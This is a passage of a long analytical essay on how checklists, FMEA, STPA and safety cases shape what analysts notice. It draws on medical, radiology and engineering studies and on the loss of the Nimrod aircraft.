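Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested diagnostic checklists with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group followed a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The rest followed the same prompt and also had a list of 17 possible diagnoses,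 which included the right one for half of their patients. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
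| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it did not, accuracy was six points lower than with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. The students' notes suggest that the list did little to stop them from considering a diagnosis it omitted. Students with the list wrote down the missing diagnosis as a candidate in 66% of these cases, compared with 69% for students with only the prompt. The study had just 87 such cases, so a moderate loss remains possible.

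The list gained 26 points when it contained the answer and lost six when it didn't, so it would improve results overall if it covered more than about one case in five. A safety team should be cautious with this calculation because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. The failures missing from a template could be rare and also the most dangerous.

The more troubling result is that students with an incomplete list were about nine points more confident than students with no help, though no more accurate. They also spent longer on each case but didn't order more tests. An engineer who has filled in a long form might feel similarly reassured, even if the form left out the danger that mattered.

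Kämmer and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from the prompt alone, which is another limit on generating more causes as a remedy. Students who received it listed about four diagnoses on average. The researchers think the instruction may have been too general, or that students needed guidance on how to come up with alternatives. An instruction to think of something else also can't supply knowledge that a student lacks.

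Radiologists have a related problem called satisfaction of search (SOS), in which a reader who finds one abnormality on an image becomes less likely to report others. A checklist might prevent this, since it sends the reader on to the next part of the image. Berbaum, in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, compared readers who used a checklist with readers from an earlier study who viewed the same X-rays and described their search aloud. The checklist group showed no satisfaction of search but was less accurate overall, scoring 0.68 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

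Part of that loss may have occurred because readers had to turn away from the image to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a spoken checklist in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*. Readers still became reluctant to report anything else when the researchers added a nodule to an image. The spoken checklist helped organise the search, especially for students, but Berbaum and colleagues conclude that it does not prevent satisfaction of search.

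Beginners seem to gain more. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students in the Detection*, gave 18 chest X-rays to 40 medical students, half of whom had a checklist of anatomical regions, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for the others. The checklist made no clear difference on images with one abnormality or none.

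Kok and colleagues suggest that experienced radiologists already have a mental routine, which an imposed list can disrupt, while students don't have one yet. This would explain why the results differ, although no single study compared the two groups on the same task. The students' scores don't separate abnormalities on the checklist from those missing from it, but seven of the 20 students who used the checklist called it incomplete and feared that it could mislead a reader. For example, an item on rib fractures might lead a reader to forget other diseases of the ribs.

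People who review software requirements documents usually work from a checklist or with no set method, as Porter and Votta explain in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. In an experiment that Porter and Votta later repeated with professional developers, some reviewers instead followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Reviewers with a scenario were better at finding the defects it targeted and no worse at finding others. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers with no method.

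This result suggests that directing people's attention to one kind of fault need not make them miss the others. It also suggests that a template's effect depends on how much work its prompts require. A heading such as "timing" reminds a reviewer to consider timing, while a procedure might have the reviewer trace each signal and ask what happens if it arrives late.

Checklists often help only modestly, even when their content is relevant. An overview from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, reports that several studies of a checklist for reading electrocardiograms found fewer errors. Other checklists of medical content often had small effects or helped only some clinicians.

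### Manuals for accident investigators

Accident investigators also search for causes, often using an official manual. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight such manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which, broadly, an accident results from a chain of events combined with existing weaknesses in the system. The manuals generally directed investigators to human, technological, organisational and informational factors.

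Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel also describe a pattern called "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", in which the causes that investigators find typically become a list of specific problems to fix. If they are right, a gap in the manual affects repairs as well as the report, because an organisation is unlikely to fix something its investigators had no reason to look for.

Their evidence that manuals influence findings is weaker than the experimental evidence on lists, because they studied what manuals instruct investigators to do. A direct test would give the same accident to comparable investigators with different manuals and compare the causes they reported. Investigators also bring their own assumptions. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite a study in which professional investigators used the term "human factor" with a range of meanings. Two investigators could therefore fill in the same heading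 in the same manual while looking for different things.

### What carries over to engineering

None of these experiments resembles months of engineering work by a team. The students in the car experiment worked alone and gave one set of estimates, and the students in Berlin spent about four minutes on each patient. An engineering team has several specialists, who may remember different things, and it can re-examine the system when something looks wrong. We can't tell from these experiments whether colleagues would fill the gaps in a printed list or all follow the same headings. Experiments in which machine-learning engineers worked with datasheets come closer to real template use.

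The estimates are also hard to apply to FMEA worksheets. A fault tree with probabilities has to account for everything that could cause the event, so neglecting the "other" branch directly causes an error. An FMEA worksheet usually has no row for all other failures, so the team never has to state how much it thinks is missing. The closest parallel is probably the lower overall estimate from people who saw a shortened tree, but nobody in that study was reviewing a worksheet.

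The experimenters also removed causes that they already knew about, so putting a branch back on the tree would remind a student about ignition faults. But real analysts can miss dangers that nobody on the team has thought of. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. Before a tree could include this danger, somebody would have had to realise that all five systems depended on cables in the same place.

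## Do different analysis methods find different hazards?

Supporters of STPA argue that a better template can help with dangers nobody on the team has thought of. An analyst using FMEA starts from the parts and asks how each could fail. An analyst using STPA starts from the harm to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause it. If the template matters as much as critics of FMEA claim, the two analysts should produce noticeably different lists of hazards. Researchers have checked this on several systems, from car brakes to an AI image generator.

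### How an STPA analysis works

Leveson and Thomas explain the method using an aircraft's wheel brakes. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which can include deaths, damaged aircraft, a failed mission or unhappy customers. The analyst then lists the hazards, each of which must describe a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. "Brake failure" does not qualify because naming a part this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They suggest a limit of about seven to ten hazards, which the analyst can break down later. For example, an aircraft could come too close to something because it decelerates too little after landing.

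The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Controllers, whether people or machines, sit above the things they control, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the example, the flight crew sit above an automatic brake controller, which sits above the brakes. The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities and the information it needs. A controller that must pulse the brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, so designers must give it data such as wheel speeds. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part.

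In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system |
| Given | Braking during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

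The second row also covers braking that is too weak, too strong or uneven. Each entry must state the circumstances, since braking is dangerous during take-off and necessary after landing. The analyst can't use the existence of a backup as a reason to drop an entry, since the backup might fail.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Even if they are right, the analyst still has to think of the circumstances to consider. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, acknowledged that people had so far applied STPA in an ad hoc way, and proposed tables that combine the possible circumstances systematically. For a train door, an analyst might check the "open" command against every combination of train moving or stopped and platform present or absent, but someone must still decide which circumstances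 to include in the table.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe command could arise, or how a safe command could be sent but have no effect. The brake controller might fail to brake because a sensor broke, because it lacked the feedback it needed, or because its requirements were wrong. STPA therefore treats broken parts as one type of cause among several.

### Leveson's argument against failure-based methods

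Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which somebody or something has to keep the system within safe limits. The traditional view treats an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to make parts more reliable, add backups or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson objects that these remedies do little when every part does what its specification calls for. On her view, safety depends on how the parts interact, so it can't be calculated from the reliability of each part alone. For example, airlines could all run perfectly reliable aircraft and still cause chaos if every plane arrived at Heathrow at 5 p.m., so air traffic control has to keep them apart.

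One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers help an aircraft to stop, but they are dangerous in the air, so they stay locked until switches detect weight on the wheels. The airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still shut, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

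An FMEA could cover part of this accident. An analyst could enter "reversers do not open" as a failure mode and give a missing signal from the wheel switches as the cause. The pilots' response is harder to place, because high engine power is the normal way to use reversers and becomes dangerous only when they stay shut. An STPA analyst has to ask when a command for high power would be unsafe, which leads more directly to the accident. This is easy to fill in after a crash, but beforehand the analyst would have had to think of a landing so soft that the switches did not detect it.

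Even when a part does break, the worksheet entry can point to the wrong remedy. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to, so the best solution was to change the software, although stronger pedals or better-trained pilots were the obvious answers.

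Leveson goes further and argues that chains of failures are a special case of inadequate control, so STPA can produce everything the older methods produce and more. The handbook reports that this happened in every comparison, and that in some cases only the STPA analysts found the cause of a real accident they hadn't been told about, but it gives few details. Sulaman and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations came from STPA's creators or people who had worked with them. One such team found 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were missing from both official analyses. The result is useful, but people who believe in a method may apply it with unusual care.

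STPA can also miss hazards. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually show which parts are physically close together or how a fire could spread. Such a diagram would therefore have given an analyst little help with the cables at Browns Ferry, although the analyst could still have thought of them when writing loss scenarios.

### FMEA and STPA on the same car

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision-avoidance system. Sulaman had applied STPA to it in an earlier study. Beer analysed it with FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. Beer listed 21 hazards and Sulaman listed 22. The researchers counted 13 as shared, leaving eight that only Beer found and nine that only Sulaman found, or 30 distinct hazards in all.

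The overlap is therefore 43%, but this figure depends on how the hazards are counted and matched. The published matching table pairs 13 of Beer's rows with only 11 of Sulaman's hazards, because two of those hazards each cover two rows. Counting Sulaman's hazards instead gives 11 shared out of 30, or 37%. Some of the pairings are also debatable. The table matches Beer's failed warning display with Sulaman's warning that stops too soon, and treats Sulaman's missing warning as a hazard Beer overlooked. Another reader could easily have matched the failed display with the missing warning.

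Sulaman and Beer also sorted the hazards by type, and a hazard could belong to more than one. These counts follow from the percentages they give:

| Type of hazard | Found only with STPA (11) | Found with both (11) | Found only with FMEA (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

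The software row is hard to reconcile with the view that older methods cannot identify software errors. The interaction row fits Leveson's argument better, since Beer missed two of the five interaction hazards and Sulaman missed none. But a difference of two hazards is small, and Sulaman, who had done the STPA, was also the first to sort the hazards. Neither analyst listed a human error, although the driver can override the brakes. The researchers suggest that the system involves too little human input for such errors to show up.

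Beer's eight extra hazards contradict the claim that STPA covers everything the older methods do, at least as Sulaman applied it. They include the failed handover to the manual brake and the attacker posing as a measuring device.

The analyses differed most clearly in the causes they listed. Beer often entered a single software defect, while Sulaman usually listed several causes, including broken sensors and lost or late signals. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this extra detail to STPA's prompts, such as "not provided". Some of the detail is repetitive, since "delayed communication" appears as a cause of 14 of the 22 hazards. Repeated mentions might be less useful to a designer than the first, but a reminder that signals can arrive late is worth having, and many of Beer's rows lack one.

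Analysts can also leave a method's prompt unanswered. Like Beer's worksheet, Sulaman's analysis has no entry for a driver who switches off collision avoidance too soon by braking briefly. STPA analysts are supposed to ask when it would be unsafe for the system to reset itself. That question could have exposed the problem, but the only reset hazard on Sulaman's list is a reset signal that fails to arrive.

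The study's main weakness is that each method had only one analyst. Beer came from industry and Sulaman from research, so they might well have produced different lists with the same template. Sulaman and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with two or more teams of three or four analysts.

### Students, power plants and an image generator

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* involved more people: 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system), so a strong group would not raise the results of just one method. For each task, the students had about two hours' training and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

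| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The figures in the first column add up to 100%. That would happen only if no two groups wrote the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for every group that wrote it. The second explanation is much more likely. The column therefore shows which groups wrote the most requirements. We can't tell from it how much of the danger each method revealed, or whether the FMEA groups missed what the STPA groups found. The column also gives trivial and vital requirements equal weight.

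Extra time probably accounts for part of STPA's lead. The STPA groups worked 23% longer than the FMEA groups and wrote 36% more requirements. They were close to the two-hour limit, so they might have written more with more time.

The share of requirement types is closer to what critics of FMEA care about, because it shows whether a group noticed different kinds of problems, such as a missing input or missing feedback. On this measure, STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven percentage points. The researchers took some of these types from Leveson's list of control flaws, which may have helped the STPA groups. Each group handed in one joint report per task, so all of these averages come from three reports per method.

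Professional engineers have also compared methods. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the electricity industry, sponsored a comparison of FMEA, fault trees, STPA and other methods for the digital controls of nuclear power plants. It concluded that no single method could handle the complexity of digital hazards. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, responded by combining STPA and fault tree analysis in one procedure. This work supports the view that the methods complement each other, but it doesn't show how many hazards each one missed.

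Having one person use both methods removes the differences between analysts. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) did this for a text-to-image system. The lead analyst drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems, and spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Three colleagues commented on drafts.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
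|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete and examined only some of the commands in their diagrams. The lists' contents are more informative. With both methods, the analyst noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, including those that particular social groups use. The system might then work badly for artists from those groups.

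Only STPA led the analyst to list problems between teams as hazards in their own right. In one, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements tells the product team too late what to filter out of the training data. The FMEA came close, as one row lists a missing filtering requirement as a cause. The difference comes largely from what the analyst chose to include. The STPA diagram showed both teams as controllers, whereas the FMEA began with the filtering steps. An FMEA of how the company sets requirements could have had a row for requirements that arrive late, but the STPA diagram made it more natural to include the people who give instructions.

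Using the same analyst for both methods has a drawback too, because someone who notices the problem with new words is likely to enter it in both analyses. This makes the methods look more alike than they would with different analysts. Rismani and colleagues also note that none of them had ten or more years' experience in safety engineering.

### Two workshops at a blood-thinner clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues avoided this carry-over by giving each method to a separate group. Both groups analysed a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other used SWIFT, a structured brainstorm in which a facilitator asks what would happen if a step went wrong. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator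 and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

The HFMEA group listed 72 risks and the SWIFT group listed 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the HFMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The HFMEA group gave its top rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work, and none had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven of those 12, including recording the wrong dose, had no match.

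The HFMEA group had six hours and the SWIFT group had two, but the extra time cannot explain why the SWIFT group found 33 risks that the HFMEA group did not. Matching risks between the lists again required judgement, and the two researchers who compared them agreed only moderately at first.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. If partial matches count as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If its 72 risks are also about 37% of all the risks that exist, the total is nearly 200. The researchers' own formula gives 190, while the two lists together contain only about 110. The calculation assumes that the groups' findings were independent. If both tended to notice the same obvious risks, the true total would be higher.

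The clinic had also gathered evidence from interviews, meetings and investigations of past incidents, and this overlapped with the workshops' findings even less. Past investigations had found that poor communication with other services, especially family doctors, was a major problem, but it hardly came up in either workshop. The task diagram covered only work under the clinic's own control, so problems that arose when patients moved between services had no obvious place on it.

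In one case, the format directly affected what people recorded. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, an important safety concern in the clinic's earlier work, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure of the process. The final list includes only a narrower version, a failure to make sure that a patient understands a new dose, which belongs to the step of ending an appointment. A reader of the list could not tell that the group had discussed the broader concern.

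Other omissions are harder to attribute to the format. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although taking a blood sample was one of the tasks they were analyzing.

### The same template in different hands

These comparisons don't show how much two teams would differ if they used the same method. Shebl and colleagues' study compared two teams using FMEA to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams worked in parallel at two hospitals in the same NHS trust, and both divided the process into the same five main steps, from starting treatment to stopping or continuing it. Each team then listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, which is 20% of the 83 distinct failures.

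The teams also gave very different scores for severity, detectability and overall risk, so they would have fixed different things first. Some of this may reflect real differences between the hospitals, but the teams produced different lists even though they used the same worksheet and had the same view of the process.

Shebl and colleagues later checked the lists against reported incidents and found that the teams had missed omitted doses and two cases in which someone had prescribed the wrong route for the drug. The researchers also sent the results to 56 other staff, but only three replied. One, a consultant, found further gaps, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

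The teams described the process itself well. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and two days in the laboratories recorded the same main steps. The teams were weaker at identifying what could go wrong at each step and how serious it would be. They mostly scored severity between five and seven out of ten, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported incidents generally expected them to recur about once a year. Neither set of estimates is necessarily right, because the teams were imagining the worst and many incidents go unreported.

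### Comparing the overlaps

| System | What differed between the lists | Items on each list | Share of distinct items on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car collision avoidance | Method and analyst | 21 and 22 | 43%, or 37% by the stricter count |
| Blood-thinner clinic | Method, people and time | 61 and 72 | About 21%, with partial matches counted as half |
| Hospital antibiotics | Team and hospital | 50 and 50 | 20% |

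Two car analysts with different methods agreed about twice as often as two hospital teams with the same method. This doesn't show that people matter more than templates, because the studies differed in other ways that affect agreement. The car analysts worked from a diagram with a few named controllers and signals, which limited what they could list. A hospital ward has many more people and many more ways for things to go wrong. The hospital teams also made longer and more detailed lists, and detail lowers the overlap. Two analysts who would agree on "wrong dose" may disagree if one writes "decimal point in the wrong place" and the other "dose based on an old weight". Each study also had its own rules for what counted as a match.

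Teams using the same worksheet can produce such different hazard lists that a difference between an FMEA list and an STPA list is not, by itself, evidence that the template caused it. In the car study, a different analyst applied each method, so either the method or the analyst could explain why some hazards appeared in only one analysis.

A better test would give each method to several comparable teams working on the same system. If two FMEA teams shared 40% of their hazards, and an FMEA team and an STPA team also shared 40%, changing the template would have made no visible difference beyond the ordinary variation between teams. If the FMEA and STPA teams shared only 25%, the template would probably be responsible for some of the gap. None of these studies had that design, though Abdulkhaleq and Wagner came closest, with one group for each combination of method and system.

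Even this test could miss what most worries critics of templates, the hazards that every team using the same form leaves out, because overlap depends on what teams write down. Both antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses, and both clinic workshops largely overlooked communication with family doctors, but nobody checked whether similar teams with another form would have caught them. The two extra interaction hazards in the car study and the late requirements in the image-generator study could reflect gaps that FMEA causes, but each comes from a single analysis.

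In practice, most organisations do not produce a second list of hazards. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, of which 49 used only one method and 48 used FMEA. The clinic study and the car study both suggest that a second analysis would find many new hazards. We don't yet know whether a hospital would gain more by giving a second team the same worksheet or a different one.

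## How safety cases direct attention towards supporting a claim

Engineers writing a safety case usually start from a list of dangers like the one FMEA or STPA produces, and argue that the system is acceptably safe despite those dangers. Because they have a claim to defend, they may look for different things than engineers using FMEA or STPA.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore operators followed under 1992 regulations, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, reasons in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that detailed rules cannot keep pace with technology, so the operator, who understands the system, should identify its risks and show how it manages them.

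### The parts of a safety case

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. The table uses them in an invented argument about Mohr's pressure cooker, with its thermostat and safety valve.

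| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The cooker is acceptably safe for home cooking |
| Context | Limits the claim or explains its terms | Home kitchens, adult cooks, the maker's instructions |
| Strategy | Explains how narrower claims support a broader one | Argue that the maker has dealt with each identified hazard |
| Assumption | States something without support | The maker has identified all credible hazards |
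| Supporting goals | State the narrower claims | The risk of explosion is acceptably low; the risk of electric shock is acceptably low |
| Solution | Refers to evidence | A fault tree for explosions, valve tests, electrical tests |

On the diagram, arrows lead from the top claim through the strategy to the two narrower claims, and from each of those to its evidence. A reader can question any link, for example by asking whether valve tests on new cookers are good evidence about old ones. The combination of a stuck thermostat and a stuck valve, which had no row on Mohr's worksheet, clearly belongs here under the claim about explosions.

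The standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. It also allows authors to leave "safe" undefined in the top claim, because the argument underneath supplies the meaning. For this cooker, "acceptably safe" therefore means protected against explosions and electric shocks.

### Hazards missing from the diagram

Suppose a cook can also open the lid while the pot is under pressure and get scalded, even if no part has broken. If nobody listed this hazard, the diagram still looks finished because every claim in it leads to evidence. GSN's symbol for unfinished work is a hollow diamond under a claim the author has not yet supported, so it can't mark a claim that is missing from the diagram.

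The only element that relates to the missing hazard is the assumption that the maker has identified all credible hazards. The standard uses almost the same assumption as its example, and it defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author can therefore follow the notation correctly without supporting a premise that the whole argument depends on.

A more careful author can justify the list of hazards itself. In the standard's insulin pump example, markers on the list of credible hazards show that the author still needs to argue that the list is appropriate and trustworthy. That argument could cite the people who took part, the methods they used (STPA, for instance) and incident reports from similar products. This evidence would show how hard the team had looked for hazards, but not which ones it had missed.

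The wording of a claim can make the gap harder to see. The York researcher Tim Kelly, whose advice the military manual summarises, warns against diagrams that support a claim of acceptable mitigation of "all identified hazards" with only a reference to a hazard log. That claim can be true even if an unidentified hazard kills somebody. If reviewers react like the people who were shown shortened fault trees, they may not notice the difference.

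### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. Its executive summary, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct low in the fuselage, and that the second most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling.

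If the overflow account is right, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority therefore considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed, which would make the fire an interaction failure.

The aircraft's safety case was supposed to catch this sort of design flaw. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

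BAE Systems listed the danger of a fire around the hot duct as Hazard H73, but never assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose at handover meetings in 2004 how much work remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding risks and rated H73 "Tolerable".

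Several statements in the safety case were also wrong, as the military manual sets out:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system protected the area against fire | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surfaces of the hot ducting cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
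| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight |

All of these errors made the aircraft look safer. According to the manual, the imaginary fire protection could also have discouraged people from thinking further about fire. An operator or maintainer could easily have corrected some of the errors, but the people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in the work, and few knew the safety case existed.

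Nimrod is only partly an example of a hazard missing from the diagram. Hazard H73 was listed and its entry was visibly unfinished, so the format exposed that gap, but people approved the work anyway. The overflow is a better example because the safety case did not identify the danger, although earlier flights had shown that it could happen. Even with each part working as intended, their positions meant that fuel from a valve just forward of the bay could run back along the fuselage and seep in.

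Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Drawing up the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm what everyone thought they knew. He also accused the project team of having "outsourced its thinking", and traced the team's weakness to years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. Those pressures would probably have damaged any kind of analysis, so the failure can't be blamed entirely on the safety case format.

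In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "entirely outsourced", though the ministry carried out one phase itself. The speech lists a dozen faults common in military safety cases, including giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, describing old aircraft as they were designed rather than as they have aged, and arguing that a platform is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

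Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when properly used. The review recommended bringing the work in-house, giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and making the documents short and easy to understand. It also proposed the name "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. According to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement on the *Nimrod Review*, the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

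Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and the military manual still uses the old term. But the manual does apply one lesson about templates. It provides no model document that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis", so that each team has to work out its own argument, although it does include a checklist for describing the operating context.

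### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticised the approach more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that one of the problems she identified is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached. An engineer who must show that the pressure cooker is safe will naturally collect the valve tests it passed, and is less likely to test the lid than an engineer who must find out how the cooker could hurt someone.

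The Nimrod case fits this description well, but a single case can't show how often this happens. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes much further, stating that researchers have shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case untainted by confirmation bias. Even if that is right, confirmation bias is a reason to abandon safety cases only if the alternatives are less prone to it.

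Some practitioners doubt that safety cases direct attention this way. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant described companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators. The participant saw no systematic bias in how assessors under safety-case regimes worked, but did see a source of bias in an ordinary technical standard, which lets developers treat previously used software as "proven in use" on what the participant considered weak evidence. This is one person's experience, but it is a fair reason not to compare bad safety cases with an ideal version of another approach.

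Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) similarly sort the objections. They reject those based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

### Arguing against the claim

One reply to Leveson is to make authors argue against their own safety cases. A "defeater" is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the grounds for believing it. A report of a scalded cook would rebut the claim that the pressure cooker is safe. Learning that engineers tested the valve only with clean water, when starchy food might clog it, would undercut the evidence that the cooker won't explode.

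*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, makes an active search for defeaters part of the method. Safety case writers develop counterclaims or whole counter-cases and record how they answered each defeater. The 2021 version of the GSN standard has symbols for these challenges. A dashed arrow leads from a challenge to the part of the argument it disputes, and a cross marks anything the challenge defeats. If the challenge is later defeated, the cross is removed.

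Defeaters address one-sided evidence by showing readers which doubts the authors considered. They help less with omissions, because readers can more easily challenge a valve test shown on the diagram than think of a lid the diagram leaves out. The templates for autonomous systems prompt authors to consider that "certain hazards have not been treated", but this prompt resembles the Berlin experiment's general instruction to list other diagnoses, which brought no reliable benefit.

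Authors can also record doubts that don't seriously challenge their argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and warns that they make the argument seem well tested. It proposes a card with fixed fields for the reason behind each defeater, the assumptions involved and the possible impact. The card matters most when authors dismiss a doubt, because a reviewer can then check why. But the card is another form, and an author who adds weak defeaters to a diagram could presumably fill in weak cards too.

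Independent reviewers should have less reason to protect the claim. Kelly argues that a safety-case regime needs people who are skilled at criticising arguments as well as people who can write them, and that organisations often neglect the critics. But independence helped little on the Nimrod, because staff at QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read the reports.

Defenders can also point out that a safety case can include claims that a worksheet has no place for. The military manual gives the example of a claim that aircrew are competent, supported by the argument that they have qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are regularly assessed, with evidence for each point. An FMEA has no natural row for this claim, because nothing has failed. An author could also claim that a valve and a duct are far enough apart, or that a control system has the right objective, and would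 then have to find evidence for it.

This is an advantage over FMEA, but a free format only permits such claims. The writers still have to think of them, whereas STPA gives analysts set questions.

### Do safety cases work?

Habli and colleagues regard the effectiveness of safety cases as a largely open question. Sujan (2016) mentions studies that suggest a lack of evidence for their value in regulatory oversight, although one of those studies is Leveson's own paper. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, but such wide use does not show whether safety cases made the aircraft safer.

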